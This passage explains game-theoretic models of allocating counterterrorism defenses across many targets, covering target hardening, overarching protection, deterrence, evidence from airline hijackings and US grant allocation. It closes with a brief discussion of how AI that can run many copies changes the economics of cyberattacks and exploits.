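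With the exponential curve, the best spending and the cutoff are the same as before. Partial hardening now has some effect, because an attacker may value a hardened target enough to strike it anyway. But attackers tend to choose softer targets, so each hardened target prevents less damage than it would if everything were hardened equally. With many targets, partial hardening has almost no effect. For example, if the attacker's values are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the defender reduces half of 100 targets to a vulnerability of 10 percent, practically every strike goes to the other half.

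### One special target among many

Bier then adds one special target to the N ordinary ones, such as a large water system in a country's capital alongside many small systems in its towns. When there are enough towns, the defender should still leave all of their systems unprotected. Whether it should protect the capital's system depends on how likely the attacker is to strike there.

Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the attacker wants only the capital's system, and that otherwise it picks a town at random. The capital's system is worth $1 billion to the defender, each town's is worth $100 million, and a unit of hardening costs $1 million. However many towns there are, the defender spends $5.5 million on the capital, which cuts the expected loss there from $250 million to $1 million. The towns are worth hardening only if there are fewer than 75.

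If the capital's system were worth $50 million to the defender, half as much as a town's, it would still get $2.5 million. Bier likewise finds that with many ordinary targets, the defender should act as if the special target were the only one of any value. This can hold even if the defender would lose less at the special target than at an ordinary one, as long as the attacker is more likely to strike the special target.

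If the attacker is instead equally likely to strike any of 10,000 systems, including the capital's, no defense of the capital can save more than $100,000 on average. Bier finds that in this case, under certain conditions, the defender should protect nothing, even if one target is worth far more than the others.

### Is defending many targets hopeless?

Bier calls defending large numbers of individual assets "a hopeless task". The political scientist John Mueller (2010) reaches much the same conclusion without a formal model in *Assessing Measures Designed to Protect the Homeland*. He counts about five million commercial buildings and 590,000 highway overpasses in the United States, and describes a federal program to protect about 200 of the most important bridges. A terrorist who gave up on those could attack the 201st bridge, or a network of overpasses where an explosion might do more damage.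 At an illustrative price of $2.3 million per structure to reduce vulnerability to 10 percent, protecting the 200 bridges would cost $460 million, and protecting the overpasses would cost another $1.4 trillion. Mueller wants planners to compare every protective measure with the alternative of doing nothing and using the savings to rebuild and compensate victims.

His argument also relies on attacks being rare, whereas the derivation assumed one was certain. If the chance of an attack during the years the spending covers is one in ten, the expected loss without hardening is V/10 instead of V, and the cutoff drops from 1,000 targets to 100.

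The pessimistic conclusion depends on several assumptions, any of which can fail. One is that the attacker strikes only once. If it struck several targets at once, hardening would save more, and the cutoff would rise in proportion to the number of strikes. The others are that the targets are about equally valuable, that the defender pays separately to harden each one, and that the defender can bear the loss of V.

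### Unequal values

When targets differ in value, the defender can work down a list from the most valuable to the least. The kth target should get money only if it is worth more than kc, because once the leveling procedure described earlier reaches it, the defender has to harden all k targets together, at a cost of kc per unit.

The next table shows how many of the ten cities in Wang and Bier's study the defender should harden at three prices. It values each city at the RAND Corporation's estimate of its expected property losses from terrorism, which ranges from $413 million for New York to $6.7 million for Seattle.

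| Cost of a unit of hardening | Cities hardened | Total spending | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | All except Newark and Seattle | $14 million | $8 million |
| $20 million | New York and Chicago | $54 million | $57 million |
| $100 million | New York | $128 million | $115 million |

At $20 million per unit, hardening New York and Chicago is worthwhile because it cuts the expected loss from $413 million to $57 million. If the cities' total value were spread evenly, each would be worth $72 million, and the defender would harden none of them.

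A long list of minor targets then does little harm. Suppose there are a million targets, and the most valuable is worth $1 billion, the second 1/2 as much, the third 1/3 as much, and so on. At $1 million per unit of defense, the defender hardens the top 31, spends about $29 million and expects to lose about $31 million. This fits the published version of Bier's paper, which concludes that defense is cost-effective for a growing number of locations only if the number of valuable ones is bounded.

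Cromwell et al. (2008) find that protecting only a few targets that well-funded terrorist groups value highly would concentrate federal money in fewer places. They prefer insurance for targets that are unlikely to be attacked or difficult to protect. Mueller's short list of exceptions includes nuclear plants, major ports and a few symbolic buildings, though he thinks reactors are already quite secure. He advises modest spending even on the symbolic buildings, and suggests that a few extra guards might have provided most of the benefit of the costly project to secure the Washington Monument.

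Bier suggests that a government might also deliberately make the values of targets more unequal. If the public came to see some kinds of attack as unavoidable or less than catastrophic, the government could concentrate on the most serious risks. She warns that public demand for protection against every possible attack could damage the economy.

### Cheap measures and shared designs

The cutoff is V/c, so it rises a hundredfold if the cost of hardening falls a hundredfold. At $1 million a unit, the defender of 1,000 identical targets worth $1 billion each spends nothing and expects to lose $1 billion. At $10,000 a unit, it spends $46 million and expects to lose $10 million. Larger classes of target need even lower unit costs. If each target is also worth $1 billion, hardening all 590,000 overpasses is worthwhile only if a unit costs less than about $1,700, and hardening five million buildings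 only if it costs less than $200.

Mueller describes a cheap standard measure that made a whole class of targets unattractive. Robbers used to hold up municipal buses for the cash that drivers kept to make change. Robbing buses stopped being worthwhile once companies required passengers to put the exact fare into a hardened lock box. The measure worked because the companies knew what the robbers wanted and could put it out of reach on every bus. Mueller doubts that this approach would work as well against terrorism, since terrorists' targets are much harder to predict. He also notes that robbers may move on to other victims, so a standard measure helps society most when it covers every target the attacker would accept as a substitute.

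A shared design also lowers the cost, because the defender pays for it only once. Suppose each unit of hardening costs $5 million to develop and $10,000 to install at each target. Hardening 1,000 targets by one unit then costs $15 million instead of $1 billion. The defender spends about $63 million and expects to lose $15 million, and the cutoff rises to 99,500 targets. If installation were free, the number of targets would no longer matter and the spending would be overarching protection, which *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection* (Haphuriwat and Bier, 2011) compares with hardening.

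If there is a 5 percent chance that the attacker knows of a flaw that defeats the design, the expected loss cannot fall below $50 million, however much the defender spends. A thousand separate designs would be even worse against an attacker who strikes once and knows which of them has a flaw, just as different locks were worse than identical ones on the fifty doors. The danger of a shared design is that an attacker may be able to use the same flaw at every target.

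### Losses too large to accept

Doing nothing is the best choice beyond the cutoff only because the loss cannot exceed V. Mueller points out that workers repaired the Pentagon fairly quickly after September 11, 2001, and that the owners of most damaged buildings could rebuild at a tolerable cost. He limits this argument to material things, since lost lives cannot be replaced.

If an attack could do $100 billion of damage, the cutoff at $1 million per unit would be 100,000 targets. On the exponential curve, a defender with 1,000 targets would spend $4.6 billion and expect to lose $1 billion, and each tenfold rise in V would add only $2.3 billion to the spending. On the reciprocal curve, the same defender would spend $9 billion and still expect to lose $10 billion.

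Chemical plants may be targets of this kind. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Facility Security* says the risk at any individual facility is very small, but the consequences of an attack could be severe. A small chance of attack lowers the cutoff and a severe consequence raises it, so the number of plants alone is not enough to answer the question.

The loss may also grow with the number of targets. Suppose each computer on a network adds $10 million worth of records, and a breach of any one exposes them all. V is then $10 million times N, so N cancels out of the formula for x. The defender reduces every computer's vulnerability to 10 percent at a cost of $2.3 million each, however many there are. With 1,000 computers, it spends $2.3 billion and expects to lose $1 billion, compared with a $10 billion loss if it did nothing.

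## When is it cheaper to protect all targets at once?

A fence protects one site, but a border guard who stops a truck full of explosives protects every site the driver might have chosen. Powell extends his basic model by letting the defender spend on border defense, intelligence or counterterrorist operations, which protect all the sites if they succeed. Haphuriwat and Bier call such spending overarching protection and include public health and emergency response in it. They point out that officials can decide fairly easily which targets to harden, but struggle to compare hardening with something as different as reducing the chance that weapons cross the border. A model can compare the two by calculating how much a dollar spent on each reduces the expected loss.

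### The crossover

Suppose an attacker has to get past the overarching protection and then past the defenses of its target. A unit of hardening costs c and cuts one target's vulnerability to 37 percent of what it was. A unit of overarching protection costs G and does the same for every target. Cutting the vulnerability of N identical targets by this proportion costs Nc with hardening and G with overarching protection, so overarching protection is cheaper when

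N > G/c.

If G is 200 and c is 1, hardening is cheaper below 200 targets and overarching protection is cheaper above.

A defender who buys only overarching protection has a lowest total cost of G(1 + ln(V/G)), where V is the loss from a successful attack. This is the formula for hardening every target with G in place of Nc, so the total does not depend on the number of targets. The table uses the earlier values of $1 billion for V and $1 million for c, and sets G at $200 million.

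| Targets | Spending plus expected loss, hardening only | Spending plus expected loss, overarching protection only |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $56 million | $522 million |
| 100 | $330 million | $522 million |
| 200 | $522 million | $522 million |
| 500 | $847 million | $522 million |
| 1,000 or more | $1 billion | $522 million |

Overarching protection is still not worth buying if G exceeds V. Otherwise, it offers a way to avoid the "hopeless task" of defending many assets one by one. Zhuang and Bier also doubt the value of hardening large numbers of targets, but they say their doubts do not extend to intelligence or border security.

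Overarching protection also does not deflect attacks from one target to another. It makes every target less attractive in the same proportion, so the attacker's ranking of them stays the same. The defender therefore doesn't need to know what the attacker wants. However, attacks may still move to another country with weaker borders.

### Why the best plan usually mixes both

The crossover applies to identical targets. When targets differ in value, the defender can start by hardening only the most attractive one, at a cost of c per unit. As the leveling procedure brings in more targets, the cost per unit rises to 2c, then 3c. The defender should switch to overarching protection when the next step would cost more than G.

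Suppose the same three targets, worth 100, 60 and 20, are defended with a budget of 2, and that hardening costs 1 per unit and overarching protection costs 1.5 per unit.

| Plan | Spending on the three targets | Spending on overarching protection | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardening only | 1.26 / 0.74 / 0 | 0 | 28.5 |
| Overarching protection only | 0 / 0 / 0 | 2 | 26.4 |
| Best mix | 0.51 / 0 / 0 | 1.49 | 22.2 |

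The defender does best to harden the most valuable target until it is no more attractive than the second, then spend the rest on protecting all three at once. If overarching protection cost 2.5 per unit, the defender would buy none until its budget passed 2.71, when it would otherwise have to start hardening the third target. With many unequal targets and a G/c of 200, the defender hardens the most valuable ones until they are about as attractive as the 200th, then switches to overarching protection.

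Diminishing returns are another reason to mix. On the exponential curve, a defender of identical targets uses only the cheaper method. On the curve 1/(1+x), each further unit of the cheaper method removes a smaller share of the remaining risk, so a defender with enough money should use both. Suppose there are 400 identical targets, G is 200, c is 1, and both kinds of protection follow this curve. The defender should spend the first 200 of the budget on overarching protection and split the rest evenly between the two. With a budget of 1,000, the mix reduces vulnerability to 12.5 percent, compared with 16.7 percent for overarching protection alone and 28.6 percent for hardening alone.

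This gain depends on the two kinds of protection being separate barriers, so that the probabilities of breaching them multiply. Yolmeh, Baykal-Gürsoy and Bier make this assumption in *A Decomposable Resource Allocation Model with Generalized Overarching Protections* and contrast it with a model by Hausken in which general and special efforts add up to a single barrier. If the efforts in the example with 400 targets added up, the best plan would put the whole 1,000 into overarching protection.

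Yolmeh and colleagues study three layers: protection for a set of cities, protection for a single city, and hardening of individual assets. In their computed examples, hardening gets a smaller share of the budget as the number of assets per city grows, until the shares stop changing. That would be expected once hardening gets no money, because the cost of the other layers doesn't depend on the number of assets. Adding cities moves money from the single-city layer to the layer protecting the whole set. But when they made single-city protection slightly more effective for the money, the patterns for that layer and for hardening changed. They conclude that planners need accurate estimates of what each kind of protection achieves, and acknowledge that such estimates are often uncertain.

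### Getting around the outer layer

Border defense cannot stop an attacker who is already inside the country. If there is a 10 percent chance of that, the first unit of border defense works against only 90 percent of attackers, and the crossover rises from 200 targets to 222. At 50 percent, it would be 400.

Additional border defense also becomes less useful as spending on it rises, because a growing share of the remaining risk comes from attackers already inside. With 400 identical targets, exponential curves and a 10 percent chance that an attacker is inside, the defender should stop adding to the border after spending about 440. Vulnerability is then 20 percent, and half of it comes from attackers already inside. Any further money should go to hardening the targets, which works against attackers both inside and outside the border.

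Overarching protection costs more when the attacker can choose its route. If there are M ways into the country, strengthening only some of them sends the attacker to the others. The defender therefore faces the leveling problem again, with routes in place of targets, and a unit of overarching protection costs Mg, where g is the cost of a unit of protection on each route. Border defense is cheaper than hardening only if Mg is less than Nc.

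The container screening program described earlier had this weakness. Bier argues that officials would also have to screen high-risk shipments coming through the ports the program left out. Yolmeh and colleagues add that spending at one point of entry mainly protects the areas near it, so even a national border may work as a set of regional defenses.

### Making an attack less worthwhile

In Bier's model, the attacker's outside option from the discussion of the security race is worth K, and the attacker attacks only if its expected gain from the best target exceeds K. K can include the resources an attack would use up, the expected retaliation, the loss of foreign aid or goodwill, and the chance to attack someone else instead.

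The outside option makes protection more valuable. In the earlier hedging example, halving the vulnerability of both targets left the chance of an attack on each unchanged. With an outside option, the same reduction also deters some attackers.

Suppose there are 100 identical targets, each worth V = $1 billion to both sides. Suppose also that hardening costs $1 million per unit, the hardening curve is exponential, and the defender knows K. To deter the attacker, the defender has to reduce the attacker's expected gain at every target to K, which takes ln(V/K) units at each.

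| Attacker's outside option | Best spending | Expected loss | Spending plus loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $230 million | $100 million | $330 million |
| $30 million | $230 million | $100 million | $330 million |
| $40 million | $322 million | 0 | $322 million |
| $100 million | $230 million | 0 | $230 million |
| $500 million | $69 million | 0 | $69 million |
| $1 billion | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When K is below about $37 million, deterrence costs more than it saves, so the defender spends as if K were zero. Above that level, deterrence is worthwhile, and spending jumps by about $100 million. As K rises further, spending falls because the attacker is easier to deter.

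Spending changes more smoothly in Bier's model because the defender does not know the attacker's values, but it follows the same pattern. When K is small, raising it makes defense more valuable because defense can then deter an attack. When K is large, an attack is already unlikely, so more defense adds little. Bier suggests that the September 11 attacks showed Americans that K was lower than they had believed, and that this led to a large increase in defense. Countries spend little on defense against their allies, who would lose a great deal by attacking.

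Deterrence can also make hardening worthwhile beyond the cutoff. If the attacker has no outside option, a defender of 2,000 such targets would harden none of them. But if the attacker's outside option K is worth more than about $607 million, the defender can deter an attack by hardening all the targets, for less than the $1 billion it would otherwise lose. Overarching protection at $200 million per unit could also deter an attacker whose K is $100 million, at a total cost of about $460 million, however many targets there are.

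A defender may also be able to raise K. In the table, raising K from $100 million to $500 million saves $161 million in hardening, so any policy that did this for less would save money overall. Bier argues that when there are many valuable targets, such policies may achieve more than hardening, and that attempts to guard every bridge or inspect every container are likely to fail without a technological breakthrough. She proposes combining the threat of retaliation with aid for those who do not attack, and improving intelligence so that authorities can intercept more attacks. Finding, stopping or disarming an attacker before it reaches a target is called interdiction.

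Bier treats all these costs as interchangeable in her model but doubts that they are in practice. The threat of retaliation, for instance, does little to deter an attacker who expects to remain anonymous or to die in the attack. Aid may do little to deter a group whose aims have nothing to do with money.

### When defense changes the attacker's effort

In Zhuang and Bier's earlier example, defense first raised the attacker's effort and then lowered it. This happens only if the attacker values the target highly enough. If the target's initial security, c, is 1, the attacker ignores any target worth 10 or less. If the target is worth between 10 and 40, any defense reduces the attacker's effort. If it is worth more than 40, defense increases the effort until defensive spending reaches the target's worth divided by 40, minus 1.

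A defender who ignores this response will therefore overestimate the benefit of modest spending on a very attractive target. The attacker always gives up if the defender spends enough, which in this example is the target's worth divided by 10, minus 1. Spending that much may cost the defender more than the target is worth to them.

Complete deterrence also requires the attacker to see the defenses. Suppose a target is worth 25 to the attacker and 500 to the defender. A defender who publicly spends 1.5 deters the attacker completely. If the attacker cannot see the spending, this outcome is not an equilibrium, because a defender who expected no attack would spend nothing, and the attacker would anticipate that. In the equilibrium of the simultaneous game, the defender spends 1.27, the attacker makes a small effort, and the attack succeeds about 0.5 percent of the time. The defender's spending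 plus expected loss is then 3.65 instead of 1.5.

### Measures that work against several threats

Natural disasters do not respond to defenses, so protection against them keeps its value as the number of targets grows. Zhuang and Bier illustrate this with a target that both terrorists and a natural disaster might strike. The defender's burden rises with the square of its total spending, so spending on one threat makes spending on the other harder to bear. With only this target, the defender spends about 1 unit against terrorism and nothing against the disaster. When they add a second target that the attacker values 30 times as much, the attacker directs all its effort there. The defender then spends 0.5 units protecting the second target from attack and 0.4 units protecting the first from the disaster.

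Zhuang and Bier conclude that the Department of Homeland Security's strong emphasis on terrorism over natural disasters may have been misplaced. Their model gives only qualitative support for this, since its numbers are illustrative and they do not recommend using it for specific decisions.

Some measures work against both threats, like the spending on the flood-prone target in the earlier example. Governments call planning for all kinds of emergencies together the all-hazards approach. According to Zhuang and Bier, this approach does not explicitly account for how terrorists will respond, and it tends to favor emergency response over prevention. An all-hazards measure need not be overarching. For example, strengthening a bridge helps it withstand both bombs and earthquakes but protects no other target.

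Recovery capacity, such as repair crews, spare transformers and hospital beds, doesn't make an attack less likely to succeed, but it can reduce the loss at whichever site an attacker or a storm hits. An attacker already inside the country cannot get around it. If one unit costs R and reduces the loss at any site to 37 percent of what it would have been, it is cheaper than hardening when N exceeds R/c, the same crossover as before.

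Sharing capacity between threats saves money. Suppose an attack would cost $1 billion, the expected loss from storms is $500 million, and capacity costs $200 million per unit. Spending and expected losses would total $905 million with a separate program for each threat, but $603 million with a single program that served both.

Recovery can also deter an attacker who wants lasting damage. According to *Risk Reduction and Deterrence*, resilience, which includes rapid recovery, may be a deterrent. If an attacker would gain $1 billion from the damage and has an outside option worth $400 million, one unit of recovery capacity deters the attacker by lowering the gain to $368 million. Recovery does not deter a thief who wants to steal data, or a group that wants publicity and gets it as soon as the bomb explodes.

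A repair crew can work at only one site at a time, whereas every site can use an intelligence warning at once. If ten attacks happen together and the defender divides one unit of recovery capacity equally among them, each site gets a tenth of a unit and suffers 90 percent of the loss. Yolmeh and colleagues also note that emergency response often covers only a city or part of one, so crews in one region may be of little use to another. The crossover at R/c therefore holds only when the attacks are few enough, and close enough to the crews, for each attacked site to receive the full capacity.

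## How well do the models match real attackers and real budgets?

Much of the case against hardening targets one by one rests on the claim that attackers will switch to another target, and the best evidence for that claim comes from airports. In January 1973, US airports began screening passengers with metal detectors, and hijackings fell sharply. The economist William Landes estimated in 1978 that without mandatory screening, and with the chance of capture unchanged, there would have been 41 to 67 more hijackings between 1973 and 1976. Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005) report in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings* that only 11 took place.

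Landes counted only hijackings, so he could not tell whether would-be hijackers had turned to other kinds of attack. Enders and Sandler (1993) studied this question in *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies*, using quarterly counts from 1968 to 1988 of transnational terrorist attacks, which involve more than one country. They applied vector autoregression, which relates the number of attacks of each type to past numbers of every type, to test whether the counts shifted after each of six policies began. After airports installed metal detectors, hijackings and attacks on diplomats fell, while kidnappings, assassinations and hostage sieges rose.

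Enders, Sandler and Cauley (1990), in *Assessing the impact of terrorist‐thwarting policies*, similarly found that tighter security at US embassies protected American diplomats but put other countries' diplomats at somewhat greater risk.

Brandt and Sandler (2010), in *What Do Transnational Terrorists Target?*, used changepoint models to estimate when the usual numbers of attacks on officials, the military, businesses and private people each rose or fell. As governments protected officials and soldiers better, terrorists attacked businesses and private people more. This is weaker evidence than the metal detectors provide, because governments hardened these targets over many years and there is no single date to test. Brandt and Sandler also find that changes in terrorists' tastes and sponsors played a part.

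### How much switching was there?

CrimeSolutions, a US Department of Justice site that rates research on crime policy, reports the pooled results of five studies of airport screening. Screening led to about 6 fewer hijackings per period and about 7 more attacks of other kinds, with no significant change in the total. The University of Alabama's *Researchers Use Economic Tools in Analyzing Terrorism* similarly reports that other attacks replaced hijackings one for one. But four of the five studies cover the years from 1968 to 1988, so they are not independent confirmations.

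A count of attacks also leaves out how much harm each one does. If terrorists preferred hijacking, the kidnappings they switched to were their second choice, but those may have been better or worse for the victims than hijackings. According to a National Science Foundation account, Sandler concluded that terrorists who attacked people instead of facilities may have carried out fewer attacks but harmed people more.

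Neither the airport nor the embassy studies had a comparison group that kept the old security. The timing is persuasive, since several kinds of attack changed when screening began, but other things changed in those years too. For example, Cuba made hijacking a crime, and Dugan and colleagues found that fewer hijackers tried to reach Cuba afterward.

Dugan and colleagues also raise a harder problem for the claim of one-for-one switching. They collected 1,101 attempted hijackings from 1931 to 2003, with the most information about the 828 before 1986, and estimated how each policy changed the time between attempts. Metal detectors and police at checkpoints reduced new attempts, but the policies had a statistically significant effect only on hijackings by people who were not terrorists. Someone who wanted a free flight to Cuba or a ransom was unlikely to turn to assassination instead, so part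 of the rise in other attacks probably had other causes. Both studies can still be right, because Enders and Sandler counted only terrorist attacks, and an effect that is not statistically significant may not be zero.

The non-terrorist hijackers are also evidence about ordinary crime. Many seem to have wanted something only a hijacking offered, and screening stopped them. The car-tracker study described earlier likewise found that other crimes hardly changed when car theft fell.

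Hardening one target can even reduce attacks on others. Dugan and colleagues describe a 1986 study by Holden, who found that each successful hijacking for extortion in the United States led to an average of two further attempts, with a median delay of 44 days, while failed hijackings led to none. An airline that stopped a hijacker therefore protected other airlines from imitators, whereas in the security race each owner's protection only endangered the others.

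Some hardening also fails, and then attackers have no reason to switch targets. Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter‐Terrorism Strategies*, found many estimates of the effect of protecting embassies and diplomats, most of which showed no discernible change in attacks. They suggest that security staff can control an airport more easily than the streets around an embassy.

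The evidence shows that some terrorists switch targets, but not that every prevented attack reappears elsewhere. This fits Bier's model, in which attackers differ in what they want, better than a model with a single attacker who is exactly indifferent between targets.

### Where the grants went

In the models, a government does best by concentrating its money on the most attractive targets and leaving minor ones undefended. Congress instead guaranteed each state 0.75 percent of the grants for terrorism preparedness, so about 40 percent of the money went out in equal shares regardless of a state's size or risk. Bier quotes a finding that this minimum was larger than most in other federal grant programs.

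The Urban Area Security Initiative, a separate program, was meant to direct money to the largest and most threatened cities. Within about a year, its list grew from seven cities to 80, including several with fewer than half a million people. Some states also spread their share thinly. California gave each county a base amount of $5,000. An official in a rural county of Washington state said, "We're getting stuff we won't use."

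*A Target-Based Model of Efficient Allocation of Federal Resources to the States* (Cromwell and Drozd, 2008) calculates that the share of the combined state and urban grants going to urban areas later rose from 34 percent to 66 percent by fiscal year 2007. The share divided equally among the states also rose, from 22.5 percent to 31 percent, while the share divided by population fell from 37.5 percent to almost nothing. The paper's own rule would spend each dollar where it reduces the expected loss most, which concentrates the money in a few populous states with many targets.

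In the figures that Shan and Zhuang collected for 47 urban areas, New York received $47 million of the $675 million in 2004 and Fresno received $7.1 million. The RAND Corporation estimated expected property losses at $413 million for New York and $0.2 million for Fresno, so Fresno got about 300 times as much as New York for each dollar of expected loss.

The next table compares those grants with the minmax allocation. Under Shan and Zhuang's three assumptions about how effective the spending is, the model funds 6, 25 or 47 areas. The expected losses are calculated for an attacker who sees the defenses and strikes once.

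| Effect of $1 million on an area's vulnerability | Areas the model funds | New York's share in the model | Expected loss in the model | Expected loss with the 2004 grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cuts it by 1% | 6 | 44% | $21 million | $258 million |
| Cuts it by 5% | 25 | 16% | $1.9 million | $39 million |
| Cuts it by 63% | 47 | 3% | Almost zero | Almost zero |

New York's actual share was 7 percent, much less than the model recommends in the first two rows and more than it recommends in the third. If $1 million cut an area's vulnerability by between 14 and 15 percent, the model would give New York almost exactly the $47 million it received.

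The critics of the grants are therefore right only if the money is less effective than that. It probably is, because a large city has thousands of possible targets and a million dollars could hardly make all of them 14 percent safer.

Guaranteeing each of the 47 areas 0.75 percent of the budget would raise the expected loss by about half, even if the government divided the rest as well as it could. The expected loss would rise from $21 million to $32 million in the first row and from $1.9 million to $2.8 million in the second.

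That loss may be acceptable. Bier cites the economist Benjamin Zycher's idea of "efficient" pork, meaning subsidies that buy enough political support to pass more urgent spending. A loss of $32 million is far below the $413 million that an attacker could expect to inflict on an undefended New York. The comparison also ignores that emergency equipment in a small state is useful after a storm. Cromwell and Drozd add that fairness is a separate question from efficiency, and would give more help to states that are less able to pay for their own protection.

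### Target values are guesses

Nobody knows exactly what a target is worth to an attacker, and in published exercises the estimates can depend heavily on which attributes are included. When Wang and Bier used only property losses and population, their model gave Washington more money than San Francisco, even though the invented expert whose ranking they used had placed San Francisco higher. Adding air departures and bridge traffic reversed the order. A second invented expert ranked Houston fourth and Philadelphia last, but with only property losses and population, the model gave Houston only modest funding and Philadelphia a relatively large amount because of its population.

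The models treat RAND's estimates of expected terrorism losses as the damage from a successful attack, but an expected loss normally already includes the chance of an attack. New York's estimate of $413 million is far less than the September 11 attacks cost. Using the figures this way may also count a city's attractiveness twice, once in the estimate and again when the model's attacker chooses a target.

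Errors of this kind are often tolerable, because doubling a target's value doesn't double the money it should get. In the earlier example, three targets are worth 100, 60 and 20, and the budget is 2. If the first target were really worth 200, the defender's expected loss would be 57 with the original allocation and 40 with the best one. If the third were really worth 40, the losses would be 40 and 32. Misjudging the value by a factor of two therefore raises the loss by 41 percent in the first case and 25 percent in the second. If all the values were wrong by the same factor, the best division of a fixed budget would not change.

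Errors about what the attacker wants can do more damage. *The Interdependence Between Homeland Security Efforts of a State and a Terrorist's Choice of Attack* (Mathews and Lowenberg, 2012) finds, as Powell does, that the defender should give more protection to the target the attacker values more. Bad intelligence can therefore leave the defender's own most valuable target exposed.

In the port and monument example, a defender less than two-thirds sure of the attacker's preferences should keep the minmax allocation rather than try to draw the attacker to the monument.

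### Attackers are not perfectly rational

According to Shan and Zhuang, critics object that game theory assumes terrorists know and calculate more than they do, and that it leads defenders to protect too few targets. Evidence from hijackings gives the critics some support, since screening did not measurably deter terrorist hijackers. Students in laboratory contests also spent more than the theory predicted and often chose the wrong number of targets.

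An attacker in Powell's model only needs to identify the target that offers the highest payoff, and a terrorist can do that roughly by scouting several sites. The minmax allocation also limits the loss from an attacker who chooses badly, which is why, in Shan and Zhuang's comparison, wrongly assuming a strategic attacker was usually safer than wrongly assuming a nonstrategic one.

The reply does not apply to attackers who seek the prestige of hitting a well-defended target, because hardening a target attracts them. Models that equalize the attacker's gains across targets do not protect against such attackers unless the defender knows how much they value the prestige.

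### Too few attacks to test the models

Lum and colleagues searched more than 20,000 studies of terrorism and found seven that evaluated a counterterrorism program with at least moderate rigor. The evidence had improved little a decade later. In *Situational Crime Prevention and Terrorism*, Freilich et al. reviewed research published between 2006 and 2016 on reducing opportunities for terrorism. They found more than 60 works but concluded that the results could not yet be summarized statistically.

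Rare attacks make testing hard even with good data. Suppose a city suffers one attack every ten years on average and a new program halves that rate. The chance of ten years without an attack is 37 percent without the program and 61 percent with it, so a decade without one is only weak evidence that the program works. The randomized patrols described earlier are hard to test for the same reason.

Unlike most attacks, hijackings were common enough around 1970 for researchers to test the models' basic claim that attackers respond to defenses. The data could not show whether a government had found the best allocation. That would require measuring how much vulnerability falls with each dollar spent, and the city studies assume this relationship.

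### Is the spending worth it?

Sandler, Arce and Enders (2008), as summarized by Mathews and Lowenberg, estimated that the increase in counterterrorism spending in 2002 and 2003 produced only five to eight cents of benefit per dollar. This estimate is consistent with Mueller's argument that every protective measure should be compared with doing nothing.

A model that divides a fixed budget cannot resolve this objection, because the budget is an input. In Shan and Zhuang's data, making every area perfectly safe against one strike would save at most $413 million in property, less than the $675 million the defender spent. If the government could also choose its total budget, and each million dollars cut vulnerability by 1 percent, the earlier calculation for the ten cities suggests that it would spend about $128 million, all of it on New York.

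Whether the spending is justified depends on the values used. Counting lives lost, several attacks over the life of the equipment, or a much costlier attack would justify more spending, and the RAND figures leave out most of this. The estimate by Sandler and colleagues has a similar weakness, because it depends on how many attacks would have happened without the spending, which nobody can observe. Defenders of the spending can't justify it just by saying that success is invisible, because that argument would justify any budget.

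Some counterterrorism spending returns much more than average. Sandler, Arce and Enders later estimated that countries gain about $200 for every dollar they put into Interpol's work against terrorism. The $200 is itself an average, and the next dollar might return far less, but the estimate supports the argument for protection that covers many targets at once.

### Which results need exact inputs

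The general advice doesn't require precise estimates. A defender who knows only that attackers respond to defenses, and roughly which targets they find most attractive, can tell that assuming a fixed probability of attack will mislead and that money should first go to the most attractive targets. The comparison between hardening individual targets and overarching protection is also fairly safe when one costs many times less than the other for the whole set of targets, because an estimate that is wrong by a factor of two won't reverse a tenfold difference.

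Deciding how many targets to fund requires much better information. In the city data, the number ranges from 6 to 47, depending on how effective a million dollars of defense spending is. Setting the total budget requires the targets' absolute values and the probability of attack, neither of which affects how to divide a fixed budget in the zero-sum model.

The cleverest results are the most fragile. The defender may weaken a target that is "too secure", steer the attacker with a public plan, or announce just enough to deter an attack. Each of these works by moving the attacker from one choice to another that it likes almost as much. The defender must know where the attacker is nearly indifferent, and a small error can send the attacker to the target the defender most wanted to protect.

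## What changes when the attacker can run many AI copies?

Hijackers were few, and those who attacked often ended up dead or in prison. The models in this field therefore usually allow one strike at a time and let the defender adjust before the next. An AI system that can break into computers is a program, so its operator can run a thousand copies as easily as one, given enough money for computing. The evidence so far concerns attacks on computers, and most of it dates from 2026.

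### Firms that were not worth attacking

In the example with three targets worth 100, 60 and 20, the defender left the third unprotected because the attacker could gain more elsewhere. Many companies rely on similar reasoning. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls them "trailing-edge organizations", firms that run old software, employ few security staff and install security updates late. According to UK government figures cited in the paper, only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing updates within two weeks, and only 19 percent had given staff any security training in the past year.

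Murphy and Stone accept that this neglect has mostly been a safe bet. There were always too few trained attackers to reach every vulnerable firm. Many people with the right skills could earn a good living in legal software jobs, and those who became attackers risked arrest. *Offense at Scale*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, calls this condition "attacker scarcity". Its example is a software company with 50 employees, which expert intruders ignore only because they have better targets.

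An attacker that can run many copies doesn't have to choose among targets, so it strikes every one where the expected gain exceeds the cost of trying. If trying costs almost nothing, the defender of the three targets with a budget of 2 loses 28.5 at each of the first two and 20 at the third. The total is 77, compared with 28.5 against an attacker that can strike only one target. On the exponential curve, no other division of the budget gives a lower total. The attacker's outside option also shrinks, from another victim or a software job to whatever else the same computing power could earn.

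If the attacker strikes every firm, protecting one no longer diverts the attack to its neighbor. This helps the owners, who no longer have that reason to compete over security.

### What an exploit is worth

An exploit is a working method of using a software flaw to break in. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, give a simple formula for its value to an attacker who wants money:

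value = profit per victim × number of victims − cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit.

The attacker pays to develop an exploit only once, however many victims there are, so popular software is the better target. Carlini and colleagues note that an exploit for a program with 10 million users costs more than one for a program with 10,000, but not 1,000 times more.

Suppose an attacker can make $1 from each victim, and that a popular program exposes 10 million victims and a niche one 10,000. If an exploit costs $1 million for the popular program and $50,000 for the niche one, the attacker would make $9 million on the first and lose $40,000 on the second. If AI cuts both costs by 90 percent, the profit from the popular program rises only to $9.9 million, but the niche program now yields a profit of $5,000. There are thousands of niche programs, and AI copies can work on all of them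 at once.

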